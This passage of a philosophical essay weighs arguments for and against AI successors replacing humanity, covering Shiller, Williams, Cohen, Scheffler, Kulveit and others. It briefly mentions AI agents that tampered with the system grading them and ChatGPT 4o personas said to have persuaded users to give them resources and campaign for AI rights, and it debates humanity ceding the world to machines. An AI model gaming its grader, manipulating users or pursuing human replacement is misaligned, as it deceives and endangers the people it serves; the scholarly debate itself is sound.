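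He does not want anyone to force this on people or to die early. Each generation would simply be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial children for company. He allows that people may have a right to natural children, and calls replacement the "good and decent thing" without insisting that it is a duty. But these concessions make extinction unlikely. Suppose that 99% of humanity stopped having children and the other 1%, about eighty million people, grew by 1% a year. In about 460 years there would be eight billion humans again. A voluntary extinction would need almost everyone's agreement for many generations. Shiller also accepts that small human communities could remain for the sake of diversity, so his proposal might well end with a few humans living beside a great many machines. (In a footnote he is less sparing of other species. He finds it about as plausible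 that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and replace it with happier artificial creatures, much as Tsiolkovsky's perfect beings did.)

Shiller replies to three objections. The first is that imperfection makes life deeper because it is good to overcome obstacles. He answers that designers could give artificial creatures whatever obstacles were good for them, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. Nor do we give children problems, such as bad money habits, just so that they can enjoy overcoming them later. The second objection is that we should improve humans rather than replace them. Shiller expects starting from scratch to be easier than repairing a body that nobody designed for repair, and even a perfected human would need a lot of food and space. The third is that humanity contributes to diversity. He replies that artificial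 creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do.

AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than our ability to repair human nature. But engineers made this progress largely by training AIs on human writing, and they cannot yet choose an AI's character feature by feature. The agents that tampered with the system grading them had vices that nobody meant to include. Shiller's assumption that designers can easily leave out our faults therefore looks weaker than it did when he wrote.

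His principle also applies only if it requires little sacrifice from us, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what we do would lose its point if we knew that nobody would come after us. A medical researcher might see little reason to keep looking for a cure that would take fifty years. Danaher replies in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that our lives gain meaning from a "collective afterlife", in which human-like lives continue after our deaths, and that artificial offspring could provide one. This would comfort people who mainly want somebody to carry on their work more than it would comfort those who want grandchildren.

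Direct replies to Shiller are rare. Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019) objects that humans have been replacing themselves with something more artificial ever since they invented language and writing, which everyone still has to learn. But people who learned to write kept having human children, and Shiller proposes that humans stop having them. Shiller himself raises a more serious response. Readers may take his argument as a *reductio*, a proof that one of its assumptions must be false because the conclusion is unacceptable. He suggests that they could deny that we can make artificial minds or ever know that we have, find something irreplaceable in humanity, or hold that we owe future generations very little.

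### Outlasting humanity

Artificial minds might be worth creating even if their lives were no better than ours, because they might last longer. Machines do not need air or food and can keep spare copies of themselves. The Sun is slowly brightening and will probably make the Earth too hot for complex life in about a billion years, and much could go wrong for humans before then.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, make a cautious version of this argument. They believe that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and that if nothing else in the universe has value, our extinction might end value altogether. They therefore want to preserve humanity, but they argue that if climate change or an incurable virus were about to wipe us out, humanoid robots that had learned to imitate our best characteristics could preserve part of what we were. An algorithm would help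 to choose those characteristics, since people might not have time to settle their disagreements in such an emergency. The plan suits slow disasters better than a nuclear war, which would leave no time to build successors unless some had already been built and stored.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, objects that the effort of creating AI successors should go into preventing extinction instead. The case for successors is least convincing when the danger comes from AI. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of friendly successors might defeat a rogue superintelligence, but Erler points out that such a network could presumably save the humans too. Erler concedes that it might be irresponsible to make no plans for the worst case, because prevention can fail. In their reply, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça say that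 their approach is compatible with trying to avoid extinction.

They are right about this, so the survival argument supports creating successors but not replacing humanity with them. Suppose that humanity has a 1% chance of dying out in any century and artificial minds have a 0.01% chance. Humans would then last about ten thousand years on average, and artificial minds about a million. Now suppose that both exist, their risks are independent, and whichever kind survives a disaster can restore the other. Both would be lost only if they died out in the same century. The chance of that is one in a million, so on average it would take a hundred million years. Some disasters would hit both kinds, especially a war between them, and restoring a lost species might be impossible. But even then, getting rid of humans would not make intelligent life safer.

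The argument also depends on who counts as having survived. Sauchelli notes that writers on existential risk rarely specify what they mean by "humanity" or "us". If some AIs could count as some of us, a future in which only they survived might not be our extinction, though changing the definition would not save anyone who died.

### Successors that feel nothing

Lavazza and Vilaça would accept successors that were rational but not conscious. Erler notes that on some theories, a person survives as long as a chain of connected memories, beliefs and desires continues. If machines could have these without any experience, we might survive our own extinction as unconscious machines. Erler doubts that many people would want to. Few of us would choose extra years spent like a sleepwalker, unaware of everything, even if we played the piano brilliantly throughout. Erler also imagines a world where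 systems like the game-playing program AlphaZero make great advances in every science and art, but nobody is conscious of them. It is hard to see what would be good about such a world.

Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. We believe that other people and animals have feelings because they behave as we do and have similar bodies. Shiller thinks the same inference could cover artificial minds if their behaviour came from processes like ours. But language models learn from human writing about feelings, so they could describe feelings fluently whether or not they had any. Their behaviour is weaker evidence of feelings than the same behaviour in an animal. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether a machine is conscious. He adds that this doubt is a precarious reason for rejecting replacement, because a better theory of the mind might remove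 it. Anyone who had no other objection would then have to accept replacement.

Some successionists expect AIs to become our moral superiors, according to the Vox definition that Torres quotes. Stewart (2024) argues in *The human biological advantage over AI* that even conscious AIs could not. In his view, fear and love are whole-body reactions that depend on a biological nervous system, and a being without one can't really understand what is wrong with hurting someone. It might imitate empathy very well, as psychopaths do, and drop the imitation as soon as its calculations changed. Stewart thinks a central nervous system has to grow and that nobody could manufacture or simulate one.

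He shows that human emotion involves the body, but not that every possible emotion must. People paralysed from the neck down receive far fewer signals from their bodies and still feel fear and love. The three billion years of evolution he describes explain how our feelings arose, but they don't rule out another way to produce them. His argument is also mainly about who is fit to lead. The case for replacement requires only that a successor have a very pleasant life, which a being with poor moral understanding could still have.

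### A bet on consciousness

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this uncertainty. Let a human future be worth 1. Let a future of successors be worth 10 if they are conscious and 0 if they are not, and let *p* be the probability that they are conscious. The expected value of replacing humanity is then:

10 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 10*p*

This is greater than 1 whenever *p* is greater than 0.1. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of consciousness would have to prefer replacement, even though it would have an 80% chance of leaving a universe without any experience.

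The value of 10 is arbitrary. If conscious successors were worth a million times as much as humans, a chance of just over one in a million would be enough, and the numbers longtermists use for digital populations would make the threshold far lower. Many people would see this as a reason to distrust the method. The worst outcome might also be below 0, because successors could be conscious and miserable. If there is a 50% chance of a future worth 10 and a 45% chance of one worth −10, the expected value is only 0.5, which is less than humanity's value of 1, so humanity should stay.

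There are more than two options, too. People and artificial minds could coexist, with humans keeping, say, a tenth of the resources. Or people could wait a century and try to find out whether the machines are conscious. If the research succeeded, humans would make way only if the answer was yes, and otherwise they would still have a future worth 1. Leaving out the small cost of the delay, the expected values are:

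| Chance that successors are conscious | Humans only | Replace now | Coexist | Wait and find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 1 | 9 | 8.2 | 9.1 |

Coexistence never ranks first because value in the calculation is proportional to resources. But it is safer than replacement, since some value remains even if the machines feel nothing. Humans might also need much less than a tenth of the resources. If they kept the solar system and the machines had the rest of the galaxy's hundred billion or so stars, the machines would lose very little, and humans would keep nearly everything they have ever cared about.

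Waiting is best in every row, and a century's delay takes up only one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. With *p* at 0.5, the delay is worthwhile if research raises *p* by slightly more than one part in twenty million. The risk of a catastrophe in the meantime matters more than the lost time. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some disaster during the century destroys humanity and any prospect of successors. Research would still only have to raise *p* from 50% to about 50.5%.

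People may not be able to wait, since everyone who could build a successor would have to hold back for a hundred years. The research done in that time might also teach us nothing. But neither problem is a reason to hurry, because even someone who shared all of Shiller's values would gain almost nothing by replacing humanity this century instead of the next.

### Alexander's conditions

Consciousness may not be enough to make a successor acceptable. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), compares two futures. In the happier one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember their human ancestors fondly, quarrel about politics and make art as incomprehensible to us as *Ulysses* would be to a caveman. In the other, a machine with no inner life kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. By default he expects something between the two, which he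 could consider a catastrophe or basically fine, depending on the details.

Besides consciousness, he hopes for successors who are distinct individuals and who care about art, science and philosophy, but he does not take any of this for granted. A society of AIs might be more like a hive mind than a nation. Any capable machine would study physics, because physics is useful, but music may be an accident of how the human brain developed. If people make art partly to impress one another, minds with a different kind of individuality might never start. Developers who optimised an AI ruthlessly for one purpose might remove whatever curiosity it had.

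These conditions are not equally important. Without consciousness there may be nothing of value, whereas a joyful hive mind with no interest in music just sounds strange. Alexander is partly listing things that humans happen to enjoy. But we know from experience that lives containing these things can be good, and we have no such evidence about the hive mind.

Even if successors met all these conditions, Alexander would feel some resistance. He imagines scientists detecting an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. He bets that even Larry Page would want humans to fight back. Alexander does not think this is speciesism, any more than it was racist for Native Americans to want English colonists not to wipe them out. He thinks rights to life, liberty and property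 outweigh the aliens' other merits, and that if they want to kill us, they are less superior than they think. He would be most willing to accept AIs that did not replace us by force. *unpicking extinction* similarly argues that it is hard to regard anyone who would murder you as a worthy successor, but that there would be nothing particularly bad about all of humanity gradually changing into something else.

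The condition about force is a good reason to resist the fleet, but it does not settle how good the world would be afterwards. Most people alive today probably have conquerors among their ancestors, and that does not make their lives less worth living. If the aliens won, their great-grandchildren might be innocent and happy. A person can believe this and still think the invasion would be a monstrous crime that humanity would be right to resist.

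### Does anyone benefit?

On person-affecting views, the happiness of future machines gives us no reason to create them, since nobody is worse off for never having existed. That argument removes most of the case for replacement but does not show that voluntary replacement would be wrong.

Shiller's example of climate policy is a problem for the simplest views of this kind. If an outcome can be bad only by being worse for someone, it is hard to explain why we should not leave our distant descendants a ruined planet, since a better policy would have produced different people. One possible answer is that if there are going to be people, we should make sure they are well off, though we have no reason to add more of them. But Shiller can use nearly the same principle to argue that, since there are going to be minds of some kind after us, we should make sure they are the happier kind.

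Many defenders of person-affecting views also accept an asymmetry, on which creating a miserable being wrongs it, because it then exists and has a complaint, but creating a happy being does it no good. On this view, creating artificial minds could wrong them and would bring no compensating benefit, so uncertainty about what their lives would be like counts strongly against it. A difficulty is that the asymmetry also counts against having human children, since some of them will be miserable.

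Others take replacement as evidence against the total view. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) offers a version of Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. In one world, a billion humans live joyful lives, and in another, a hundred trillion AIs have lives barely worth living. If each human life is worth 100 and each AI life 0.01, the human world contains 10<sup>11</sup> units of well-being and the AI world 10<sup>12</sup>, so on the total view we should prefer the AIs. Hendrycks also asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that turns electricity into bliss thousands of times more intense than anything a human can feel, and most people would call the sale a betrayal.

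He proposes that an agent should instead multiply each being's well-being, *w*, by its connectedness to the agent, *c*, and add up the results:

value = sum of *c* × *w*

A utilitarian sets *c* to 1 for everybody, while a complete egoist sets it to 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else. Hendrycks wants something in between, in which *c* measures how much of the agent's own pattern of memories, relationships and projects another being carries. A city or a nation can have such a pattern too. When several beings carry the same part of a pattern, they split the connectedness for that part. If *n* identical AIs are the only carriers of 2% of a community's pattern, each has a connectedness of 0.02/*n*, so together they contribute 0.02 × *w*. A trillion of them therefore add no more than one would, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

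The formula has unwelcome results of its own. A thousand identical minds in agony would count for no more than one. Artificial minds could also use the formula, and if they had little in common with us, they would be entitled to give our well-being very little weight and might replace us with a clear conscience. Hendrycks recognises this danger, which is why he wants AIs to form close ties with particular people.

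A repugnant result is not enough to refute the total view, because philosophers have proved that no theory of population can satisfy a short list of conditions that nearly everyone finds plausible. Rejecting the total view would not defeat the case for replacement either. Shiller's artificial creatures have excellent lives, so someone who cared only about the *average* quality of life would also prefer them to us. Shiller also warns that we are biased judges, since we are the ones who would be replaced. This is true, but our objections may still be sound.

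### Complexity, negentropy and potentia

Some successionists measure a successor's worth by something grander than well-being. But people can agree about a measurement and still disagree about whether it measures the right thing. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives an example from its language-model analysis of arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute Eugenia Kuyda's evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness, but he doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is the good she set out to measure.

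Complexity is a popular candidate for cosmic value, because brains, civilisations and most things that people love are complex. But under one exact definition, Kolmogorov complexity, the best possible universe would be pure noise. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million copies of the letter A have very little, because a short program can print them. A novel has more, and random text of the same length has more still, because it has no patterns that would let a shorter program produce it.

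Physical measures do no better. Entropy is roughly the number of ways particles could be arranged without changing how a thing looks overall, and it is highest when everything has spread out into a uniform gas. Negentropy is the gap between a system's entropy and the highest it could have. It would be greatest in a universe frozen at absolute zero, although it sounds more promising than entropy because living things maintain a lot of order. All three measures are highest in a world where nobody exists to enjoy anything.

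A successionist could reply that any value looks foolish at its extreme. Someone who maximised happiness might fill the universe with identical blissful minds, and even Shiller thinks something would be lost if we did that to the Earth. But that universe, though monotonous, would at least contain happiness, while a universe of frozen matter would contain nothing of value. So negentropy can't be what makes life good, and at most it is something living things happen to need.

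Faggella's potentia, the whole set of powers by which living things persist, might seem open to the same objection. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a commentator who says he used to hold the view, takes the word to mean something like "the spark of life". He thinks Faggella must show that humanity is inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and asks by what standard anyone could judge that. But Faggella needs to show only that humanity is inferior. People can think that something would be better than humanity without despising humanity, just as they can prefer a new hospital to an old one that has served them well. Shapiro makes a stronger point when he says that even if machines were superior, it would not follow that they should take over the cosmos.

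Sympathetic readers of Faggella answer that he is asking what kind of process should shape the future, not proposing potentia as a quantity to maximise. On their reading, he favours a process that keeps opening up new abilities and new kinds of value while respecting individuals. Nobody can maximise such a process, so critics have no absurd final state to point to. This is a fair defence against the comparison with negentropy.

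But it makes potentia less useful for ranking successors. Without a scale, Faggella has to rely on judgement to say that one being has more potentia than another. We can see without measuring anything that a dog has more abilities than a bacterium, but it is harder to show that greater abilities mean greater worth. An adult has far more powers than a newborn baby, yet hardly anyone concludes that the adult's life is worth more. An immortal paperclip machine might have more powers of survival than any animal, and Faggella rules it out only because he separately requires a successor to be conscious. Even a conscious successor with enormous powers could be wretched, and more potentia would then only prolong its misery.

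## Is it wrong to prefer humanity, and who may decide?

Even without a scale for ranking minds, a successionist can ask why humans should get special treatment. This is the serious argument behind Page's insult to Musk. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer's principle is the equal consideration of interests: a pain of a given strength and length is equally bad whatever the species or skin colour of the one who feels it.

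The usual answer is that humans have something other animals lack, such as reason or language. Singer replies that some humans lack it too. A newborn baby cannot speak or plan, and a grown pig can solve problems that the baby cannot. People who protect every human and no pig must therefore be relying on species itself. Singer still accepts treating beings differently. A pig has no use for a vote, and he thinks it is usually worse to kill a being that has plans for its future. But he bases these differences in treatment on what each being is like rather than on its species.

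This argument does not require a being to be biological. Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed in "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" (2014) that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they are made of different materials or one grew in a womb and the other was built in a factory. Singer and Agata Sagan wrote in 2009 that a movement for robot rights would begin once we had good reason to think that a robot was conscious. On this view, someone who ignores a machine's suffering because the machine runs on silicon makes the same mistake as a racist.

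This is a strong argument against cruelty to conscious machines, but a weaker one for replacing humanity. Equal consideration covers humans too, and eight billion people have an interest in staying alive. The argument best supports succession in a case like Shiller's, in which nobody dies early and the successors have better lives. Anyone who still wants a human future must then appeal to something besides well-being. The principle could also favor machines over living people if machines felt things much more intensely than we do. If a power cut caused a machine a thousand times as much suffering as it caused a person, the machine would have the stronger claim on the electricity.

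### Williams and the aliens

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of putting humans first in *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006, three years after his death. He begins by denying that the universe has a point of view. People who look at the stars and decide that human life is insignificant think it has failed a test of cosmic importance, but Williams argues that no such test exists. This refutes one argument that de Garis's Cosmists give for building artilects, that human preoccupations are pathetic beside a trillion trillion stars.

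If nothing is important to the universe, people who favour humans need only claim that humans are more important *to us*, not that they are more important in an absolute sense. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking how clever or self-aware they are. Williams thinks this differs from racism, because racists who have to defend themselves usually resort to false claims about intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" is a reason by itself. He grants that a critic could take this as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes.

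He then asks Singer why self-awareness or rationality should affect whether we may kill something, if being human does not. If the answer is that we value these abilities, we value human beings too. If the answer is that a world with more rationality in it is better, Williams suspects that the argument is again assuming a standard of value held by the universe itself, one that happens to favour the abilities we have. One could raise the same objection to Faggella's potentia.

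Singer can answer this objection, since he thinks that suffering is bad for whoever suffers, which does not require a cosmic point of view. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* add that people who deny that humans are more important are judging from a human point of view, just as Williams is.

Utilitarians often imagine an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally and whose wishes should guide our choices. Williams also objects that anyone who really took in all the suffering in the world would find it an unendurable nightmare and would destroy the planet to stop it. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes Singer's answer that the observer would take in all the happiness too, and that only an extreme pessimist would then want to destroy everything. Grau sides with Williams because he doubts that the happiness would much console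 a sane being in such torment. But people can give suffering equal weight without feeling all of it, just as a health minister can tell which of two epidemics is worse without feeling every death.

Animals cannot argue with us, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. Williams ends the essay by imagining aliens who can argue with us. They are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and as much of our culture as they need to. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would appeal to an ethical idea we already have, loyalty to one's species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques.

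In a harder version of the case, Williams supposes that the aliens, who know our history well, conclude that we are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. People who had dismissed loyalty to humanity as a prejudice might feel reluctant to go, but they could not be sure that their reluctance was more than another prejudice. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" would be the only question left to ask these people.

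Singer accepts the challenge. According to Grau, he finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever decide that we had to go. But if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he says, we should overcome our tribal instincts and reply, "I'm on the side that does what is right". Savulescu answers less directly, saying that humans could resist out of self-interest. Grau considers this a change of subject, since Williams had asked whether they could resist on moral grounds. Savulescu also writes that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives rather than continue the human line.

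Singer's answer is consistent, but it assumes a judge who is never wrong. Real humans could not check whether the aliens had understood our history or just wanted the planet. We also have moral grounds for resisting that do not depend on species. Killing people who want to live violates their rights, as Alexander argued about his alien fleet, and killing the aliens would violate theirs too. Williams's dilemma is hard mainly for people who think that only consequences matter.

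Savulescu's main objection is that species is an arbitrary category, defined by chromosomes and by who can breed with whom. He imagines finding out that half the people we know are made of silicon, and expects that we would not much mind. Grau replies that the "human being" we care about is an everyday idea, older than genetics, and that our silicon neighbours would still count as human under it. This is a good defence of Williams, but if silicon neighbours can be human, so can uploads, and perhaps artificial children who grow up among us. Loyalty to humanity would then give us a reason to reject only those successors who are strangers to us.

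Loyalty also needs limits. The teaching notes raise the question of which loyalties are acceptable, since people can also be loyal to a race or a nation, and a racist can also ask which side you are on. Family life suggests a limit. Parents may spend their savings on their own child when strangers need the money more, but they may not steal a stranger's kidney for her. Similarly, people may work to keep humanity going even if something better could take its place, but they may not torture conscious machines for their own convenience. Singer's best examples are mostly about cruelty, so they do not count against this limited preference.

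### Could posthuman heirs preserve what matters?

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out that billions of people will die, many of them horribly, even if humanity never goes extinct, and asks what makes extinction so much worse. The key difference seems to be that extinction leaves no survivors. If this matters because of all the happy lives that would otherwise follow, machines could supply happy lives too, and perhaps more of them. Three philosophers have given other explanations, which make humanity harder to replace.

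Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that we have a reason to keep humanity going besides the wish for more happy lives. Humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and the appropriate response to such a thing is to sustain it. People who want a bird species to survive do not usually think there should be as many of the birds as possible. On this account, we need not create happy people merely to increase their number, but the end of humanity would still be terrible, and a trillion happy machines would not make up for it.

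Whether posthuman heirs would be enough to preserve humanity depends on what "humanity" is, which Frick leaves open. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, observes that few people, when pressed, think it is just all living humans. They seem to regard it as something like a corporate body that exists independently of its members, as a company can outlive its founders. If humanity is like this, and is valuable for its art, science and morality, then enhanced descendants could carry it on, and machines raised in our traditions might too. But posthuman heirs could not carry it on if its value is that of a species, like a rare bird's. Frick's reason for preserving humanity may also require less than most people want. A few million humans in Bernal's zoo would keep the species alive, so anyone who considers that a catastrophe must also hold that humanity should flourish.

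In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) makes a more general case for a bias in favour of what is already valuable, even when we could replace it with something of greater value. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, and in either case a better specimen is not an adequate substitute. The essay *Alignment and succession* gives an example of this kind, in which engineers design a forest where the trees grow handholds for climbers, peaches and walnuts hang overhead and there are no mosquitoes. The author thinks such a forest would be "pretty awesome" but would not want it to replace all other forests.

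A defender of replacement can try to account for such examples. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that a consequentialist, who judges acts by the value of their results, can count history as a source of value. The pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation is worth more than an otherwise identical pen, so whoever keeps it may be keeping the more valuable thing. To rule this out, Sass imagines an old building and a new one that is better by a hundredth of a unit, even after counting everything, including history. Many people would still keep the old building, which suggests that they have a stronger reason to preserve value than to create it. The consequentialist can answer that, despite the stipulation, these people still think the old building is worth more.

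A hundredth of a unit is also a very small margin. Cohen says his bias holds only within limits, and Sass finds those limits unclear. If we gave existing things double weight, humanity would keep its place against successors worth 1.9 times as much, but lose it to the successors in the earlier bet on consciousness, who were worth ten times as much. If we applied a bias strong enough to resist any successor to everything, we could never replace a dangerous building or a bad constitution. So Cohen needs humanity to be a special case. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, finds problems with two ways of explaining the conservative's intuition and prefers a third, which he calls "object-affecting" and which resembles the person-affecting views in population ethics.

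On Cohen's view, replacement also differs from transformation. His conservative would refuse to let machines replace a dwindling humanity, even if the machines were better. But a thing can change a great deal and still be the same thing, as a sapling does when it grows into an oak. People who gradually became posthuman might be conserving humanity, if enough of it continued at each stage. However, a long series of acceptable steps could still end somewhere that nobody would have accepted at the start.

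Scheffler uses two thought experiments to argue that we depend on later generations. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks us to suppose we knew that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after our own deaths. Most of us would be horrified, even though we would not lose a day of life. Part of the horror would be for our families, so Scheffler adds a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everybody has become infertile and the last generation lives out its natural span. He expects that people would still find many of their activities pointless. Yet people live meaningful lives knowing that they themselves will die, so Scheffler concludes that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

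Shiller's voluntary replacement resembles the infertile world, except that the last humans would have machines for company. Danaher's artificial offspring could continue our mathematics, but they would have no use for a cure for cancer. Scheffler's argument also depends on what people care about, and that can change. Someone who grew up with artificial minds might be as glad to leave the world to them as we are to leave it to our grandchildren, and Scheffler's argument would give that person no reason to insist on human heirs.

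### Dignity

Other critics of posthuman futures appeal to human dignity. Most of them wrote about genetic engineering and drugs, so they were objecting to the transformation of human beings. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, argued that people's repugnance at human cloning can express wisdom they cannot fully put into words. He also thought a life without ageing or death would lose much of its seriousness. He feared a world like the one in *Brave New World*, by Julian Huxley's brother Aldous, where people are comfortable but no longer love or long for anything. But repugnance alone is not a reliable guide, since many people once felt it at marriages between black and white people.

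The political scientist Francis Fukuyama was more concerned about equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he argued that if we strip away a person's class, looks and talents, an essential human quality remains, which entitles everybody to the same minimum of respect. He called this quality "Factor X" and thought it came from the whole combination of human traits rather than from reason, feeling or any other single one. He feared that people who engineered themselves into something better might claim greater rights than everyone else. This fear is not far-fetched, since Grau reports that Savulescu admitted that, on one version of his own theory, smarter people "DO have more of a right to live".

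The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) that a woman whose parents had chosen her genes to suit their plans might not be able to see herself as the sole author of her life or as their equal. She could challenge how they had raised her, but she could not challenge her genes in the same way. He made an exception for preventing serious diseases, since we can presume that she would agree to that. The argument applies even more to artificial minds, whose makers may choose their desires as well as their abilities. It is a reason against building Shiller's happy creatures to order, though it would not justify mistreating them once they existed.

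Leo XIV (2026) gives a religious version of the case in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching. In its third chapter, on technology, dominance and the promises of AI, the pope discusses transhumanism and posthumanism as "underlying narratives", then turns to the limits, the heart and the grandeur of the human person. He finds the authentic form of the wish to be more than human in grace, which in Catholic teaching is God's free gift and cannot be engineered. Fedorov, by contrast, thought that God wanted people to overcome death by their own work. The pope also takes up "two cities and two loves", an allusion to Augustine, who contrasted people who love God above themselves with people who love themselves above God.

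In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God made them in his image, whatever their abilities, so a machine could never outrank a human by being more capable. This is a firmer foundation than Factor X for those who accept it, but people who do not believe in God need another reason to think ability is irrelevant.

Bostrom answered the secular critics in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005). He argues that human and posthuman dignity are compatible, because dignity depends on what we are and could become, not on our origins. Cancer, malaria and dementia are natural, so we cannot assume that we should keep whatever is natural. In reply to Fukuyama, he notes that modern societies already give equal rights to people of very unequal abilities and have extended these rights to groups they once excluded. In reply to Habermas, he says that a child with better health and a better memory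 would have more choices in life, and that children whose genes are the result of chance did not choose them either.

Bostrom's reply to Fukuyama works while differences in ability are fairly small. No human is able enough to rule all the others without their help, so even the most gifted people have had practical reasons to accept equality. Posthumans far more able than anyone alive might have no such reason. Bostrom is also defending the dignity of beings we might become, and he gives no reason why people who did not want to become posthuman should make way for those who did.

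Samuel wants to defeat the successionists, but she also objects to the idea of a fixed human nature. In her Vox article she quotes Leo's call to "remain profoundly human" as an example of a humanism that locates value only in humans as they currently exist. On this view, technology may cure diseases but should not augment the species. She finds this insufficient because "human" has never been a static category. A farming diet reshaped our ancestors' jaws, and algorithms are now reshaping our attention. But something that has always changed can still end. Latin turned into Italian over many centuries in which parents and children could always understand one another. Other languages died out, rather than developing further, because conquerors forced their speakers to give them up.

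Samuel agrees with Williams that value is always value to someone, so she also rejects measuring humans against a cosmic standard. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, similarly objects to the word "superhuman". She argues that a machine does not become more than human just by solving problems faster, because people can also feel joy and love and reflect on their own lives. She asserts that AI tools are "dark inside", but nobody has a reliable way to check this, and AIs have become far more capable since she wrote.

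### Who may decide?

Even if all these objections fail and replacing humanity would make the world better, it would not follow that a few people have the right to do it. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses life-saving surgery, and replacement would not even be for humanity's benefit.

Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, lists several arguments about legitimacy. One is that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wants machines to inherit it will probably have to use force or trickery, neither of which makes it right. He adds that people now alive have no right to choose extinction on behalf of all possible future humans, or to betray the generations who struggled to get us here. These last two arguments are less convincing. As Hanson noted, many of our ancestors would dislike how we live now, but few people think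 we have wronged them. If merely possible people had a right to exist, every couple who decided not to have children would be violating it.

Kulveit is more persuasive about irreversibility. We do not fully understand consciousness or value, so replacing humanity might destroy something important that we had never noticed, and nobody could bring it back. He also thinks that humans could become much wiser, both individually and together. If a much wiser humanity decided after long reflection to hand over the world, that would be very different from losing it through competition between companies. Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, and then treating it as support for whatever succession is likely to happen if nobody prevents it.

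The Terrans object to being put at risk without their consent. Suppose that a thousand engineers build a machine that has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is about 800 million, only a hundred of them engineers, and nobody else had a say. Even a worldwide vote could not authorise the gamble, because a majority has no right to risk the lives of a minority who refuse. The Terrans, as de Garis imagines them, violate this principle themselves when they plan to kill a few million Cosmists, many of whom have done nothing except hold an opinion, for the sake of billions of other people.

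The builders can reply that everybody imposes risks on others without asking, as drivers do every day, and that requiring unanimous consent would forbid almost everything. But the risk from each driver is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and voters can remove the governments that set the speed limits. Creating a successor at a one-in-ten risk of killing everybody would meet none of these conditions. The builders' better reply is that delay also has victims, since about sixty million people die each year and a superintelligence might save many of them. For some people this is a good reason to gamble on helpful AI, but it cannot justify replacing humanity, because that would take the future away from the people the AI was supposed to save.

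Shiller, Goertzel and Sutton all try to answer the complaint by making succession voluntary. People do not need the world's permission to remain childless or to get a brain implant. But a choice is voluntary only if people understand roughly what they are choosing and can refuse without being ruined. If employers hired only enhanced people, or machines outbid humans for land, humanity might dwindle without anyone using force, but it would be misleading to say that people had agreed to it.

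Even a free vote might not show what people would want without manipulation. Kulveit notes that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, have already persuaded users to give them resources, become emotionally dependent on them and campaign for AI rights. A far more capable system could win a referendum on succession even with a poor case, and its skill at persuasion would not be evidence of insight into ethics.

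Consent also limits how far succession can go. Some people would surely go on having human children, so respecting their choice would lead to coexistence rather than complete replacement. Williams considered such an outcome for his aliens, who might be too different from us to share a life even if we all accepted the same moral principles. The best we could do might be to sign a non-aggression pact and live apart. If humans became the weaker side, they would have to rely on posthumans to keep such a pact, unless they had already secured a way to enforce it.

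Artificial minds may also have claims of their own. If people build conscious machines, anyone who controls or deletes them without their consent will face much the same complaint that the Terrans make against the Cosmists. Machines that do not exist have no such complaint, so nobody wrongs them by declining to build them. Humans can therefore decide on their own whether to create conscious machines, but they cannot fairly decide everything that happens afterwards.

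Asking AIs about their feelings won't settle what we owe them, because their answers are weak evidence either way. Kulveit describes opposite pressures on what they say. Chatbot personas that spread by winning people's sympathy do better if they claim to be conscious, while companies often instruct their assistants to deny it. Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but also thinks it unsound to deny flatly that AIs could be moral patients.

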